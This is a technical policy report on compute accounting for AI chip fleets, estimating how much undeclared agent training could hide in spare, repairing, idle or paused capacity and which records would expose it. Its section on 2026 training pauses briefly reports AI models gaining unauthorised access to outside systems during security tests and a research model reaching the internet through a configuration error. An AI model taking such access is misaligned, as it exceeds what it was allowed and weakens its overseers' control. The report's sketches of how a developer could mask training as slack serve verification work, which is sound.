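# Unused and loosely tracked AI compute: how much undeclared agent training it could hold, and what records would reveal it

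## What a compute declaration must add up to

AI developers train and run their models on specialised processors called AI chips, and the largest developers buy or rent hundreds of thousands of them. The computing these chips supply is usually called compute. Compute accounting is a proposed way to check how a developer uses it. A verifier, such as a regulator, an auditor or another state, works out how much compute the developer's chips supplied over a period, then checks that the developer's declared uses add up to nearly all of it.

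Declared workloads never turn quite all the chip-hours a developer pays for into useful computation. Chips break, sit idle for lack of customers, sit in racks without power, or run programs that crash. The remaining chip-hours are called slack. A developer who wanted to do forbidden training inside a known data center could run it in the slack and explain the missing hours as breakdowns or idle time.

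This matters most for a rule that allows some kinds of AI and forbids others. *Keep The Future Human*, a policy proposal, would permit "Tool AI", meaning systems under strict human control with guaranteed limits on any autonomy. It would bar systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until developers can guarantee that the systems are secure. Under such a rule, a developer would still train models in its data centers. An inspector who found a data center busy could not tell from that alone whether the work included agent training, which teaches a model to pursue goals over many steps with tools.

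No such rule is in force. The accord that Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on 29 September 2026 provides for independent audits, but its standards are voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, class audits of the compute that cloud providers supply to each customer as "novel", and note that as of July 2026 US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access. The closest existing practice is in the European Union, where guidelines under the AI Act explain how to calculate a single model's training compute from hardware records. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical report, follows them stage by stage. Such a report omits every chip that was not used to make the model. Lifland (2026), in *Verified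 Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls for broader disclosure, in which companies regularly report how they use their compute and outside auditors check the reports.

### The balance

A declaration for a whole fleet has to satisfy one equation:

**installed chip-hours = declared uses + documented slack + unaccounted remainder**

A chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour, whether or not it computes. The left-hand side therefore needs only the number of chips and the length of the period. The count should include chips in a data center that don't have power yet. If the developer rents chips, the cloud provider has a second record. Avellar and Grunewald would have the provider add up the hours of each customer's jobs and compare the total with the hours billed.

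Declared uses are the workloads the developer has reported. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists the main ones at a frontier company: training stages, evaluation, experiments, internal use of models by staff, and service to outside customers. According to the paper, companies probably already track their compute meticulously for cost reasons, and sorting it into categories is harder. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a database that records each workload's chip type, GPU-hours (chip-hours on graphics processors, the most common AI chips), user, model and data.

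Documented slack is the hours that the developer cannot assign to a declared use but can explain from records, such as a repair log. The remainder is the hours that are neither declared use nor documented slack, and the unaccounted share is that remainder divided by the installed total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim as having a data center keep a registry of what its chips did, let others verify it, and then show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

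A small remainder is not enough on its own. A developer could log chips as broken while using them to train an agent, or declare a permitted job and overstate the hours it took, and the equation would still balance. The verifier has to test the first two terms on the right as well as the size of the third.

### Counting chips of different kinds

Fleets mix several generations and makes of chip, so the number of chips alone is a misleading measure of compute. An H100-equivalent expresses any chip as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip released in 2022. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, converts each chip by dividing its rated 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's newer GB200 equals 2.53 H100s, and Amazon's Trainium2 equals about 0.66. Actual performance may differ from these ratings.

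All the worked examples use an imaginary reference fleet of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. Over the 8,760 hours of a year it supplies 8.76 billion chip-hours. Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025 show that real developers are of this order:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
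| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity, and Epoch divided that power among Nvidia's chip generations in line with Nvidia's sales. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services was 1.64 million. For Google and Meta, Epoch had to guess how much of the parent company's fleet goes to the AI laboratory. The fleets have probably grown a lot since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that imply roughly a fourfold increase for OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026.

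Outside estimates are too imprecise to supply the left-hand side of the balance. Even for OpenAI, the interval is 940,000 H100-equivalents wide, nearly a whole reference fleet. A verifier would need an actual count of chips, with serial numbers, and an agreement on which chips to include. For example, they would have to agree whether to include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch puts this compute at up to about a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, and OpenAI may have no operational control over it.

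### From hours to operations

Chip-hours measure availability. The work itself comes in operations, the additions and multiplications that make up a model's calculations (FLOP, for floating-point operations, with FLOP/s for the rate per second). Avellar and Grunewald connect the two:

operations = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

One H100 running at its full 8-bit rating would perform about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. No real job reaches that rating, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the number of operations a model strictly needs, divided by the number the chips could have performed at their full rating in the same time.

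The number of operations needed for training is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it processes. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses this rule. A model of 32 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens needs 1.92 × 10²³ operations. That takes about 67,000 H100-hours at an MFU of 40%, and about 135,000 at 20%. A verifier who accepts the lower efficiency without evidence could therefore miss about 67,000 H100-hours of other work.

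Unlike model FLOP utilisation (MFU), hardware FLOP utilisation also counts operations that the chips repeat. During training, recomputing an intermediate result is often quicker than fetching it from memory. Training needs six operations per parameter per token, two of them in the forward pass, in which the model produces its output. A job that repeats the whole forward pass performs eight, so an MFU of 30% corresponds to a hardware utilisation of 40%. The repeated operations also draw power, which complicates any comparison between measured power and declared work.

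The common measures can differ widely for the same chips. Suppose the owner has ten chips for one day, or 240 chip-hours, and assigns them all to one team, which runs a training job on eight and keeps two free. The job has the utilisation figures just given. It then crashes and loses the last four hours of progress, everything since its latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights from which training can resume).

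| Measure | Full-speed chip-hours | Share of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated: assigned to a team | 240 | 100% |
| Occupied: held by a running job | 192 | 80% |
| Utilised, all operations performed | 76.8 | 32% |
| Utilised, only operations the model needs | 57.6 | 24% |
| The same, without the work lost in the crash | 48 | 20% |

Every row in the table above is a truthful answer to how busy the chips were. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) draws similar distinctions for Google's own AI chips, the TPUs, by multiplying three fractions: the share of the fleet's time in which jobs hold all the chips they need, the share of that time that yields progress saved in a checkpoint, and how close the program comes to its ideal speed. (Chips in the first state are "allocated" in the paper and "occupied" in the table.) The first fraction exceeded 95% for jobs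 of every size in the internal fleet studied. A developer could quote a figure like that in good faith, but a verifier could learn very little from it about the number of operations performed.

### Why the kind of training matters

Developers first pre-train a large model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then prepares the base model for use. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers today mostly train agents this way, starting from a base model they already have. Each token takes more computation than in pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts eight operations per parameter, or ten if a second copy of the model serves as a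 reference. But the runs can be short. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 25,147 GPU-hours for the main phase of continued pre-training and 763 for the reinforcement-learning run behind the released model. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), one run that trained a 32-billion-parameter model for agentic coding took 256 H100s about 16 hours, or some 4,100 chip-hours.

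Both are small efforts beside a frontier developer's, and the first ledger omits tests, discarded runs and retries, but the direction is still clear enough. Pre-training a frontier model ties up thousands of chips for months, and a developer would find it difficult to pass that off as downtime from breakdowns. If a rule permitted tools but barred agent training, the developer would already have a lawful base model, and the barred training would take less compute than pre-training.

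The compute used for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate from hardware records. *Thomson* gives a utilisation of 85.0 ± 1.2% for continued pre-training, against 35.0 ± 16.5% and 56.3 ± 19.3% for its two reinforcement-learning stages. A verifier who knew only the hours of the first reinforcement-learning stage could misjudge the work done by nearly half in either direction.

### What counts as a large violation

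Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, divide verification into four subgoals. The verifier must establish:

- that the developer really did the work it declared (1.A)
- that the declared work complies with the rules (1.B)
- that declared clusters have no large undeclared uses (2.A)
- that no large undeclared clusters exist (2.B).

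A developer intent on cheating would target the weakest check, so a failure in any one check undermines the rest. Slack is a problem for subgoal 2.A. One way to meet that subgoal is compute accounting, for which Baker and colleagues outline three methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another way, in which the verifier records a fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data center and the developer later shows that the declared workloads match it.

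Baker and colleagues define "large" as the amount of computation that thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. For example, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days would provide 10.8 million chip-hours, or 0.12% of what the reference fleet supplies in a year. A developer who accounted for 99% of the fleet's annual chip-hours would leave 87.6 million unaccounted for, enough for eight such projects. Dean and Larsen think that robust auditing could hold the error to about 6% even against a company trying to cheat. If that error applied to all the reference fleet's chip-hours, it would come to 526 million, enough for 48 such projects.

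Baker and colleagues suggest that a higher threshold, in the hundreds of thousands of chips, might be more practical given the size of frontier projects. A run on 100,000 chips for 90 days takes 216 million chip-hours, or 2.5% of the fleet's annual total, so accounting for 99% of that total would rule out an undeclared run of that size. But agent training on an existing base model may fall well below this threshold. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training but acknowledge that future agreements may have to cover post-training too.

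How much a developer could hide therefore depends on the slack itself, which comes in five kinds:

- **Spare chips, chips under repair and chips not yet switched on.** The developer has them on site, but no job is running on them.
- **Capacity held for demand peaks and for runs on hold.** A team or service has a claim on these chips and leaves them partly or wholly unoccupied.
- **Failed, cancelled and repeated runs.** The chips worked, perhaps at full efficiency, and the developer has no finished result to show for it.
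- **Research clusters and experiments that nobody itemises.** Here the computation may be useful to the developer, and what is missing is a description specific enough to check.
- **Chips that are running but doing little work.** A declared job holds them, yet performs far fewer operations than they could deliver.

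## Spare chips, chips under repair and chips not yet switched on

A developer can call a chip "spare" in four situations, which differ in how easily someone could train a model on the chip and in what an inspector would notice.

| Kind of spare | What it would take to compute with it | Physical trace |
|---|---|---|
| Hot spare: installed, powered and networked, ready to replace a failed chip | Starting a job | Power draw and heat rise above the idle level, and network traffic appears |
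| Cold spare: boxed, on a shelf | A server with a free slot, plus power and a network connection | The chip leaves the storeroom, and its serial number turns up in a running server |
| Chip under repair or awaiting replacement | Nothing, if the fault was minor or the diagnosis wrong; otherwise a repair or a new part | The same as for a hot spare if the chip stays in its rack; shipping records if it goes back to the manufacturer |
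| Delivered chip waiting for power, cooling or a building | Electricity, cooling and networking for a whole hall | New chillers, generators and power lines, and a higher electricity bill |

Large training jobs need hot spares because their chips work in step. If one chip fails, the others stop until a replacement is ready and the whole job has reloaded its latest checkpoint. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta reserves a few chips as standbys because returning all the chips to the company's internal cloud and requesting a new set could take up to five minutes.

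Some servers labelled "spare" are busy. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a simulator of cluster failures, distinguishes powered servers that wait for one training job from servers in a "spare pool", which run other work until the job needs them. A developer who listed the servers in the pool as spares and also declared their other work would count the same hours twice.

Reinforcement learning can often do without machines kept only as spares. Some of its machines generate the model's attempts at tasks (rollouts), while others update the model. According to *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025), a rollout machine can replace a failed updating machine if both are the same type and in the same data center, and if rollouts and updates don't strictly alternate. A verifier could reasonably ask why such a job needs a large reserve of idle machines.

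### How often chips fail

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model released in 2024, on 16,384 H100 chips. Pattabiraman and colleagues cite 466 failures over 54 days, 78% of them due to hardware, though the total may include planned stops. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the average time between hardware failures as 2.78 hours, but that figure is 54 days divided by all 466 failures. Counting only the hardware failures gives about 3.6 hours.

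Individual chips fail rarely. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives the probability that a server with eight chips fails within H hours as 1 − e^(−8H/T), where T is the average time between failures for one chip. Based on the Llama 3 figures, T is about 45,600 hours, or just over five years. A server then has a 0.42% chance of failing on a given day, so about 4.2 of every 1,000 servers fail each day.

For jobs on more than 32 chips, the time between failures falls in proportion to the number of chips, according to research that *SPARe* (2026) cites. The rate per server should therefore stay roughly constant as jobs grow. Published rates vary more than this suggests:

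- Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring job on about 32,000 chips. They credit earlier fixes and the "aggressive isolation" of misbehaving chips for a fall in computing faults. Memory faults are now the leading cause.
- The same paper gives one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 chips. With eight chips to a server, that is 6.4 a day per 1,000 servers, nearly three times the rate at 32,000 chips.
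- *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes at 100,000 chips, or about 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers.

The number of spare chips a developer needs also depends on the type of chip. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that H100s run less than a third as long between memory errors as A100s, the previous generation. A developer could therefore cite a published figure to justify either a small reserve or a large one, so a verifier would need the fleet's own failure log to check the claim.

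### How large a spare pool should be

The average number of servers out of service equals the number that fail each day multiplied by the number of days each one is out. A 16,384-chip job uses 2,048 servers, and at the Llama 3 rate, 8.6 of them fail each day. If each is out for two days, about 17 are out of service at any moment.

Seventeen spare servers would not be enough, because failures sometimes cluster. When the job runs out of spares, all 16,384 chips sit idle, whereas keeping one more spare server ties up only eight chips. Another spare is therefore worth keeping if it would prevent more than one hour of stalling in every 2,048 hours. If failures are independent and random (a Poisson distribution), this rule gives 31 spare servers. On average, 17 of them replace servers under repair, and the other 14 are working but idle.

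| Assumptions for the 2,048-server job | Failures a day | Average number away | Spare servers needed | Share of job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 rate, 11.6 hours away | 8.6 | 4.2 | 12 | 0.6% |
| Meta's 2026 rate at 32,000 chips, two days away | 4.7 | 9.4 | 20 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 rate, two days away | 8.6 | 17.3 | 31 | 1.5% |
| 5% of servers fail each month, two weeks away | 3.4 | 47.8 | 70 | 3.4% |

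The 11.6 hours is the average repair time if every failed server spends two hours in automated testing and a fifth then need two days of manual repair. Pattabiraman and colleagues use these repair times in their simulation but stress that their settings are hypothetical. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), the 5% is the upper end of a range that IBM reported, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. The two weeks are an assumption. All four rows count every interruption as a lost server, which overstates the need because a restart fixes some faults. They also leave out failures of shared equipment, such as a network switch, which can take out many servers at once.

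Other work suggests reserves of a similar size. Pattabiraman and colleagues simulated a job that needs 4,096 servers and recommended a pool of 4,160, or 1.6% more (their text also describes this as 32 extra servers, which would be 0.8%). At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues kept enough standby machines to cover a day's failures 99% of the time.

Small clusters need proportionally more spares because a few simultaneous failures make up a larger share of the total. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes four backup servers for a pool of 60, and *From Detection to Recovery* reports three out of 63. A frontier developer could not fairly use those 5% to 7% reserves to justify keeping the same share of a million chips spare.

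Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. They studied 855 days of records from 1,168 Nvidia chips (A40s, A100s and H100s) in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. They then simulated a month-long job on 800 chips and found that it would need 5% more chips if each recovery took five minutes, and 20% more if each took 40 minutes.

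The 20% would be weak support for a developer's claim to need a large reserve, because the simulation gave each chip a 1% chance of failing every hour, about 450 times the Llama 3 rate. Even at that rate, only about five of the 800 chips would be out of service at once if each returned after 40 minutes. Most of the 160 extra chips must serve another purpose, presumably making up for time lost in stalls.

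The same study puts each server's availability at 99.5%. On average, servers ran for 67 hours between errors and took 0.3 hours to restore. The calculation assumes that every error took a server out of service, which the researchers acknowledge is conservative. They also report 5,700 server-hours of downtime. If all 206 of Delta's A40 and A100 servers ran throughout the period, that is only 0.13% of their time. The H100 results are preliminary because Delta's operators were still introducing those chips.

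### Chips recorded as defective that still work

Even an honest developer's repair log can list chips that could still train a model. At ByteDance, a whole job can sit idle during the search for the exact machine at fault, so the company's software removes an entire group of suspect machines, including healthy ones, which Wan and colleagues call "over-evicting".

Other faulty chips work most of the time but occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, a problem called silent data corruption. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that heavy training can expose defects in marginal chips that would probably pass the manufacturer's stress tests. So if a chip declared defective works when an inspector tests it, the inspector can't conclude that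 the developer lied.

The operators in *From Detection to Recovery* kept problem servers out of large jobs but still gave them to users who needed only a single server. Such servers could also suit rollouts for agent training well, because each rollout machine runs separately. A crash interrupts only the attempts on that machine, and other machines can take them over, whereas the same crash in a large pre-training job would stop thousands of chips.

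Chips under repair could supply a significant amount of compute. The reference fleet would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers. At the Llama 3 failure rate and with two days per repair, about 8,400 chips would be out of service at any time. If 22% of them still worked, which is the share of Llama 3 failures not attributed to hardware, those roughly 1,850 chips would supply 16 million chip-hours over a year. That is more than the 10.8 million that 5,000 H100s supply in 90 days. However, the servers under repair would change every few days, so a hidden job would have to keep moving between them.

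A verifier should treat any chip that still has power and a network connection as a hot spare, whatever its status in the repair log. The developer can rebut this by disconnecting the chip, and a power meter and a chip register could confirm the disconnection. If the chip goes back to the manufacturer, the verifier can also check the manufacturer's records.

### Chips waiting for power and cooling

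Chip makers book a sale when they deliver the hardware, sometimes to a firm that assembles servers, so chips can count as sold before they are in use. Epoch AI assumes that they start running in a data center 0.5 to 2 quarters after the sale, with a median of about one quarter. There is little direct evidence on this delay, but the cloud company CoreWeave disclosed an installation time of about three months, which it had cut to weeks by late 2025. Technical problems can lengthen the wait. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months after delivery.

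The share of chips waiting to be switched on depends on how fast the fleet grows and how long installation takes. If a fleet grows by a factor g each year and chips take L years to install, the share in operation is g^(−L). A fleet that quadruples in a year has 29% of its chips waiting if installation takes three months, and half if it takes six months. A fleet that has stopped growing has almost none waiting, apart from replacements.

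Epoch AI estimates that 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running (90% interval 55–88%), as were 74% of Meta's (62–91%). That leaves Google with the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s not yet running and Meta with 0.6 million, though some of these chips may have been in transit or with a server assembler. The figures cover the whole companies, not only their AI laboratories. They are calculated from an assumed lag between acquiring chips and running them, so they aren't evidence for that lag. A developer that rents its chips has little of this slack, because the cloud provider owns the chips that aren't running yet.

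Satellite images can show how many chips a site could run. Epoch AI measures the site's chillers and cooling towers and infers its power capacity from them, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own.

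Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis that belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is an example. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers there in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counted 121 in September. Both put the cooling capacity at about 200 megawatts. By October, according to Epoch AI, a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips was running, and the site's computing equipment could draw 239 megawatts.

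On 13 January 2026, new cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus 2 was almost complete, but Epoch AI's estimate of the power in use had not changed. Six days later, Epoch AI posted that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB200) at full power, even in winter. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (3DTested, 2026), a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, reports the post and puts the site's cooling capacity at 350 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing equipment's power rose to 490 megawatts in April and 946 megawatts in June.

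If each chip used 2.2 kilowatts, as in the first cluster, 350 megawatts of cooling would support about 160,000 chips. None of these sources establishes how many chips had arrived in Memphis by January, so the other 390,000 were not necessarily sitting idle there. The operator could also have run more than 160,000 chips at a lower speed, because cooling limits total power rather than the number of chips.

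Between delivery and full service, operators power chips on and test them. Delta's H100s had a mean utilisation of 20% at this stage, and some ran no jobs at all. Operators have good reason to test thoroughly, since most of the serious memory errors on Delta's other chips occurred during testing. But stress tests and training runs both load chips heavily, so a developer could log a training run as a stress test.

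### Low and high figures for the reference fleet

The low figure is for a developer that rents all its chips and has them all in service, with 12 spare servers for every 16,384-chip group, as in the first row of the sizing table. The high figure is for a developer with 31% of its chips waiting to enter service, as in Epoch AI's estimate for Google, and the rest needing the 70 spare servers in the last row. Neither figure includes boxed spares, which would add computing capacity only if the developer had free slots for them.

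| Million chip-hours a year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Spares in working order | 33 | 63 |
| Chips under repair | 18 | 136 |
| Delivered chips not yet in service | 0 | 2,716 |
| Total | 51 (0.6% of the fleet) | 2,915 (33%) |

Most of the high figure comes from chips without electricity, which can't train anything. Only the working spares are certain to be usable, and they supply 33 to 63 million chip-hours. If every chip under repair in the high case also worked, and new chips had power for the last two weeks of a 13-week wait, the usable total would be about 620 million chip-hours, or 7% of the fleet's annual supply. Two-thirds of that total would come from chips being tested before entering service.

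## Capacity held for demand peaks and for runs on hold

Developers also leave working chips idle because they expect to need them later. Many of these chips are held for running finished models for users, which developers call serving or inference. Demand changes with the time of day, so a service with enough chips to answer everyone promptly at its busiest hour has more than it needs at other times. Its headroom is the number of chips it needs at the busiest hour minus the number in use now.

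Headroom is largest at night and returns every day. A developer may also hold idle capacity for three other reasons:

- A surge reserve covers sudden jumps above the normal daily peak, such as the rush after a product launch.
- A site-loss reserve lets the remaining data centers carry the load if one fails. A service with its chips spread evenly over N sites has to keep 1/N of them free at the peak, which is a quarter for four sites and a tenth for ten.
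- Booked capacity waits for a training run that has not begun, or that the developer has paused.

Frontier developers don't appear to publish the size of their surge or site-loss reserves, but there are reasons to doubt that a surge reserve must be large. *Simple is Better* (2026) notes that when requests approach capacity at Bailian, Alibaba's model-serving platform, the platform commonly reroutes them to a less busy cluster or, in non-critical cases, rejects them. Demand is also fairly predictable. In *WarmServe* (2025), a simple forecast based on records from previous days and recent hours predicted each model's peak load with an average accuracy of 92.7%.

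### From a load curve to idle chip-hours

Two numbers are enough to calculate how many chip-hours the daily cycle leaves free:

free chip-hours = (peak chips − average chips) × hours

As a share of the chips needed at the peak, this is 1 − average ÷ peak.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published both numbers for the service that ran its V3 and R1 models, for one day in February 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the disclosure. Each server running the service held eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

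| | Servers | Chips | Chip-hours in the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 278 | 2,224 | 53,376 |
| Average | 226.75 | 1,814 | 43,536 |
| Difference | 51.25 | 410 | 9,840 |

The daily cycle therefore freed 18.4% of the capacity needed at the peak. According to the disclosure, DeepSeek runs the service on all its servers during busy daytime hours, then uses fewer at night and gives the rest to research and training.

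DeepSeek's costs fit this account. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025) reports that the company put the cost of the service at $87,072 for the day, exactly $2 for each of the 43,536 chip-hours. DeepSeek evidently charged the service only for the servers it occupied. The other 9,840 chip-hours would appear in the accounts of whichever teams used them, so a verifier who saw only the service's figures would not learn how DeepSeek used those chips at night.

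These are a company's own figures for a single working day, and the result depends heavily on the period measured. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, analysed 6.12 billion requests to one serving platform between April 2025 and April 2026. The daily and weekly rhythm persisted throughout, but daily requests also rose until late summer and autumn, then declined into early 2026. A developer that bought enough chips for the busiest day of the year would have spare chips even at the busiest hour of most other days. If the typical daily peak were 80% of the year's highest, DeepSeek's spare share would rise from 18.4% to 35%.

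The result also depends on whether the developer counts each model separately. *C2CServe* (2026) describes a three-week Alibaba trace of 89 models in which the median active model was idle for 96% of the hours. But the models were busy at different times, so their combined demand was smoother. Suppose two models each need 100 chips at their own peak and 20 otherwise, and their peaks never coincide. Reserving chips for each model separately would take 200 chips, but a shared pool would need only 120. A verifier should calculate headroom for the pool, unless the developer can show that the models cannot share chips.

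### Why requests are a poor guide to free chips

When requests fall, chip use falls by a smaller proportion. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers two weeks of activity on a platform that serves AI agents on more than 10,000 chips. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but chip utilisation fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%, and power stayed at 80%.

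The difference greatly affects an estimate of slack. Suppose the night lasts eight hours and demand is steady for the rest of the day. If the number of chips in use followed requests, the cycle would free 27% of daytime capacity over the 24 hours. If it followed utilisation, the cycle would free only 6%. A developer could truthfully report the fall in requests and still give the impression that far more chips were free than was the case.

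Models also differ in how many chips they occupy for a given number of requests. On the same platform, two models each received about 9% of requests, yet one typically occupied over 13 times as many chips as the other. A verifier would therefore need to know each model's traffic and how many chips were assigned to it over time.

This platform drew 80% power at night while handling less than a fifth of its daytime requests, so steady overnight power use is not in itself evidence of undeclared training.

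The dip may also become shallower as agents take over more of the work. Zheng and colleagues found that automated triggers started 35.8% of tasks, and that these tasks were spread more evenly over the day than those started by users. But they were smaller on average, so they probably used less than 35.8% of the chip-hours.

### What fits into a gap of a few hours

Headroom is scattered, with some chips free at one site for part of the night and others free elsewhere at different times. Large pre-training runs can't use scattered chips well, because their chips have to work in step over fast connections. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI built its Astra model on a training run that used more than 100,000 chips. A developer could not carry out such a run on servers that it must return to users every morning.

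Reinforcement learning for agents is easier to split up, because the machines that generate rollouts run separately. Each machine sends back mostly text and scores, and needs a fast link only when it collects updated weights. Generating a rollout is inference, so servers that were answering users an hour earlier already have suitable hardware and software.

The attempts can also be short. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median task started by a user lasted 21.1 seconds, and 99% finished within 24.5 minutes. A machine that abandoned a 24.5-minute attempt at the end of an eight-hour night would lose about 5% of its time. These tasks came from ordinary use, and a developer might train agents on much longer ones, but it could save the state of an unfinished attempt and continue it the next night.

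The machines that update the model are harder to fit into the gaps because they have to work together and need fresh rollouts. Rollouts from an outdated copy of the model are less useful for training. A developer could keep a small group of updating machines running all day and add rollout machines at night. It could also run both kinds at night and save a checkpoint each morning.

If DeepSeek's 9,840 free chip-hours all fell within an eight-hour night, they would equal 1,230 chips free throughout. The agentic-coding run in *Correctness vs Efficiency* took about 4,100 chip-hours, less than half of DeepSeek's free total. DeepSeek's service was tiny compared with the reference fleet.

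The reserves held for demand surges and site losses could run the same kind of work. The developer would need the chips back within seconds or minutes, but a machine generating rollouts can stop almost at once. So a developer can have a real need for a reserve and still train on it for most of the year.

### Chips freed by the 2026 pauses

Pausing a training run can free far more chips in one place than an overnight drop in demand. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 after their models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests.

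On 20 July, OpenAI shut down its training container service, which supplies isolated environments for running code, and then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

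OpenAI has not disclosed how many chips the large run needed. If it needed 100,000, and they stood idle from 20 July to 28 August, the hold would have freed 93.6 million chip-hours. That is 1.1% of what the reference fleet supplies in a year, counting each chip as one H100.

The chips probably were not idle for long. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety. Some of the safety work takes a lot of compute. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored.

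The most specific evidence is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). On 7 August the company further restricted work on Astra because the model might be able to carry out cyberattacks. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed had been allocated to Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

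OpenAI concluded that when new controls restrict one kind of work, compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses." In this case it went to more reinforcement learning, the main method for training agents. OpenAI was free to do this and reported it openly. But under a rule that barred agent training, a verifier who confirmed only that a particular run had stopped would miss barred training of another model on the same chips.

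The 85% figure covers one week in August. For the earlier period, OpenAI reported that reinforcement-learning compute fell sharply while its teams adapted to the new restrictions, and that most of the Astra-class experiments still running were testing safety and security improvements. It did not break down where the other chips went.

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks on models it had not yet released. An environment is the set of tasks and tools in which a model practises. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments remained paused. Anthropic gave no account of any chips the pause freed, and there may have been few, since a run can drop some environments and continue with the rest.

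OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October. Because internal inference had stopped too, this pause also freed chips that had been serving OpenAI's own staff.

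Outsiders had little way to check any of this. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the summer pause as self-reported. It quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who said it is "always hard to tell from the outside" whether a company is sincere about pausing. Power readings would not have confirmed the pause, because the replacement work also uses power.

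Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had some access to OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), their pilot review found security weaknesses, and they had not verified OpenAI's fixes. Such a review doesn't establish what a company did with its chips. Anthropic wrote that any coordinated industry slowdown should be "legible and verifiable", and an allocation record for paused runs would be an obvious part of that.

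### Does a compute shortage leave anything idle?

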